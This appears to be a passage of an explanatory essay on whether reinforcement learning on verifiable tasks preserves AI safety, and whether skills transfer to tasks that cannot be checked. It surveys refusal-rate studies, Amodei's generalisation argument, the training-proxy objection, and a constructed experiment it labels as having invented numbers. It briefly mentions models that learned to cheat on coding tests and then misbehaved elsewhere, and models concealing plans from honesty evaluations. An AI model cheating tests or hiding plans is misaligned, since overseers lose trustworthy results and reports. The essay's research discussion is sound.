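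Both runs that improved safety started from the mathematics model, the least safe of the four starting models. The rate rose in the other four RLVR runs. Three of those increases are small enough to be chance, but the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is not, since each figure has a standard error of only about one point. On the four smaller sets, that model's rate changed by at most 2.5 points. RLVR harmed safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did in this comparison, but it didn't preserve safety in every case.

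### Why training on mathematics might leave refusals alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a response as the result of two steps, in which the model picks a general path, such as working step by step, and then picks the words. If *p*(*r*) is the original probability of path *r* and *g*(*r*) is how often that path earns the reward, the ideal result of training is a new probability proportional to

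*p*(*r*) × exp(*g*(*r*)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training therefore favours paths that succeed more often. Safety stays exactly the same if a path's success has no statistical connection with its safety.

Suppose a model uses paths A and B equally often, and training shifts the split to 75% A and 25% B. If both paths give a safe response 90% of the time, the overall rate of safe responses stays at 90%. But if A is safe 80% of the time and B is always safe, the rate falls from 90% to 85%.

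When success and safety are connected, the researchers have only a general limit on how much safety can change. In this example the limit is 50 percentage points, ten times the actual change, so it gives a developer little assurance. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters to solve equations and to respond to harmful requests. Finding out whether success and safety are unconnected in a real model therefore requires experiments.

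### Contrary results from 2026

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve published versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Five were trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, each on a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. On a second benchmark, the mathematics version was less safe than the pretrained model, at 39.2% against 35.4%.

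The versions differ in both their data and their rewards, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either. But they make it hard to defend a general claim that such training is harmless.

Step-by-step reasoning may itself weaken refusals. Users can switch it on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing any parameters. When Latif and colleagues switched it on, the rate of unsafe final answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points at all four model sizes they tested, although the rise for the largest model could be due to chance. A language model judged the answers in both experiments.

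In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-trained models they came from, using prompts that tend to draw out abusive language. The average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original models and 31.4% for those trained with methods like GRPO. Even when the instructions prohibited toxic content, the average rose from 13.5% to 20.9%. Stereotyping increased more after GRPO-style training than after supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The paper also reports a fall in its safety score from 80% to 20%, but this was in distilled models, so it isn't evidence about RLVR.

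Cho and colleagues' average and Kini and colleagues' finding can both be right, because refusing a dangerous request and answering an ordinary one without abuse are different behaviours. A developer would need to test both behaviours after training, along with any others that matter.

Training for capability can also have good side effects. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that RLVR aimed only at capability made models' written reasoning easier to monitor, though the size of the gain depended strongly on the training data. The paper suggests that training probably narrowed the models to more predictable reasoning patterns. Developers can't rely on this effect, because Yu and colleagues found that RLVR often made the written reasoning less important to the answer.

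### Preserving safety is not creating it

A model that keeps its safety behaviour through training on checkable tasks must have learned that behaviour elsewhere. After GRPO on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave harmful responses to 52.6% of the prompts in Cho and colleagues' largest set. On the physical safety prompts, the rate was about 78%, much the same as before. The safest models in their table had gone through Qwen's instruction training before RLVR.

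Latif and colleagues tried to restore safety in a small reasoning model called VibeThinker. They rewarded it according to a language model's grades, which are labels, instead of using checkable problems. Their method needed only 30 training prompts and lowered the measured rate of unsafe responses, but the same language model judged the responses in both training and the final test.

A model's conduct on one task can carry over to others when the reward depends on conduct. In Shen's experiments, penalizing a model for breaking rules also improved its compliance with some rules it hadn't been trained on. Bad conduct can spread too. For example, models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved elsewhere. Good conduct didn't follow from skill alone in either case.

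### Amodei's case for broad training

These experiments used fairly small models and a narrow range of tasks. Developers of frontier systems expect broader training to transfer more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

Amodei compares reinforcement learning now with pretraining several years ago. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and its improvement on that text barely carried over to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices without being trained to do so. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is following the same course, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. In his account, developers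 add tasks to make the model general and don't need to cover every skill.

Patel objected that people who really expected models to generalise wouldn't emphasise verification so much. Amodei answered, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

He was less sure about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. He called this his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", though he was almost certain that developers had a reliable path to these tasks too. If he was wrong, he expected AI to master the verifiable tasks and many others, but not all.

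Amodei was discussing what AI systems will be able to do, which is the second kind of transfer. Even if he is right, a system that can plan a mission to Mars won't necessarily report the plan's risks honestly. His comparison with pretraining is also imperfect, because researchers could see GPT-2 generalise by measuring how well it predicted other kinds of text, but no such measure exists for tasks that nobody can verify.

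### The training-proxy objection

In a reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute accept that models already do some hard-to-specify tasks well, including writing, but doubt that training on verifiable tasks is the reason. People can judge most writing reliably, so developers can train on human feedback or on a model's criticism of its own work. Developers can't rely on these methods for tasks that people judge badly, so good writing is weak evidence that training on verifiable tasks will carry over to them.

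Their wider objection concerns *training proxies*, which are easier-to-check tasks that developers train on, hoping the skill will carry over to the *true task* they care about. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A program can score these predictions. Some transfer is plausible, because a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest or dishonest.

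But the model learns only what those evaluations measure. If they all test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model being trained could learn to predict every result without learning how to detect another model that is concealing a plan. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations it is based on.

Developers can't easily tell whether good behaviour has carried over. Someone would have to judge the experiments that the trained model designs, and if people could do that reliably, developers could have trained the model on designing experiments directly.

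This argument doesn't show that transfer fails. A model trained only on predictions might design excellent experiments, but nobody would have good grounds for saying that it does. This is a serious problem when the experiments determine whether to deploy a powerful system.

Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about a separate problem, that a skill which transfers in testing might weaken in new situations. Developers can reduce this weakening by continuing to train the system on data from actual use.

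### Partial ways out

Researchers can test transfer with two kinds of task that Bowkis and colleagues suggest for measuring an agent's judgement: tasks that only experts can judge, and research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. For example, researchers without medical training could train a model only on questions they can check, then ask cardiologists to grade its assessments of difficult cases. The cardiologists' grades are labels, but the researchers would use them only to measure transfer.

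For finished research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older, weaker models in some experiments, because more results have appeared since those models' training data ended. But a proxy that works for an older model may not work for a newer one.

The most ambitious answer is a theory that predicts which proxies will transfer, based on what happens inside a network or on the mathematics of learning. Researchers would test its predictions on tasks with known answers, and a long record of correct predictions would give some reason to trust it where nobody can check the result. Bowkis and colleagues list developing such a theory as an open research problem, and none exists yet.

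### An experiment from training to scoring

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing proxies on finished research but don't report a completed experiment. The following design is a constructed example with invented numbers. It tests whether learning to predict the results of honesty evaluations helps a model judge how far research findings apply to new situations, which is the sort of judgement a safety assessment needs.

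1. The researchers choose a model whose training data ended on a known date. They collect 400 findings about AI behaviour that were published after that date and that other teams have since tested in a new setting. Some findings held up and some didn't.
2. They train one copy of the model on the proxy. It reads descriptions of an AI system and an honesty evaluation, both from before the date, and gives the probability that the system passes. A program rewards it according to its squared error.
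3. They train a second copy for the same length of time on mathematics, to find out whether any extra reinforcement learning would have helped. They leave a third copy as it was.
4. They train a fourth copy directly on the true task, using a separate set of findings with known outcomes. This shows how much improvement is possible.
5. Each copy reads the original report of each of the 400 findings, with all mention of later work removed, and says whether the finding held up. A program compares its answers with what happened.

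| Copy | Correct | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 61% | 0.05 |
| Proxy | 70% | 0.5 |
| True task | 80% | 1 |

The last column shows the performance gap recovered, with direct training on the true task as the upper limit. The proxy copy gained 10 points, half of what was possible, and beat the mathematics copy by 9 points. With 400 independent findings, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.3 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

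However, findings that share a method or an assumption would count for less, as with the ten related safety studies. The researchers also have to set some findings aside for testing. If they try 50 proxies on the same 400 findings and choose the best, its score will partly reflect luck, and they can measure how much only by testing that proxy on findings they haven't used.

A deeper limit is that every finding concerns a question people managed to settle, and such questions are probably easier than the ones nobody has settled. To apply the result to an unsettled question about a more capable system, researchers would have to assume that the proxy works as well there, which is itself an assumption about transfer from easy questions to hard ones.
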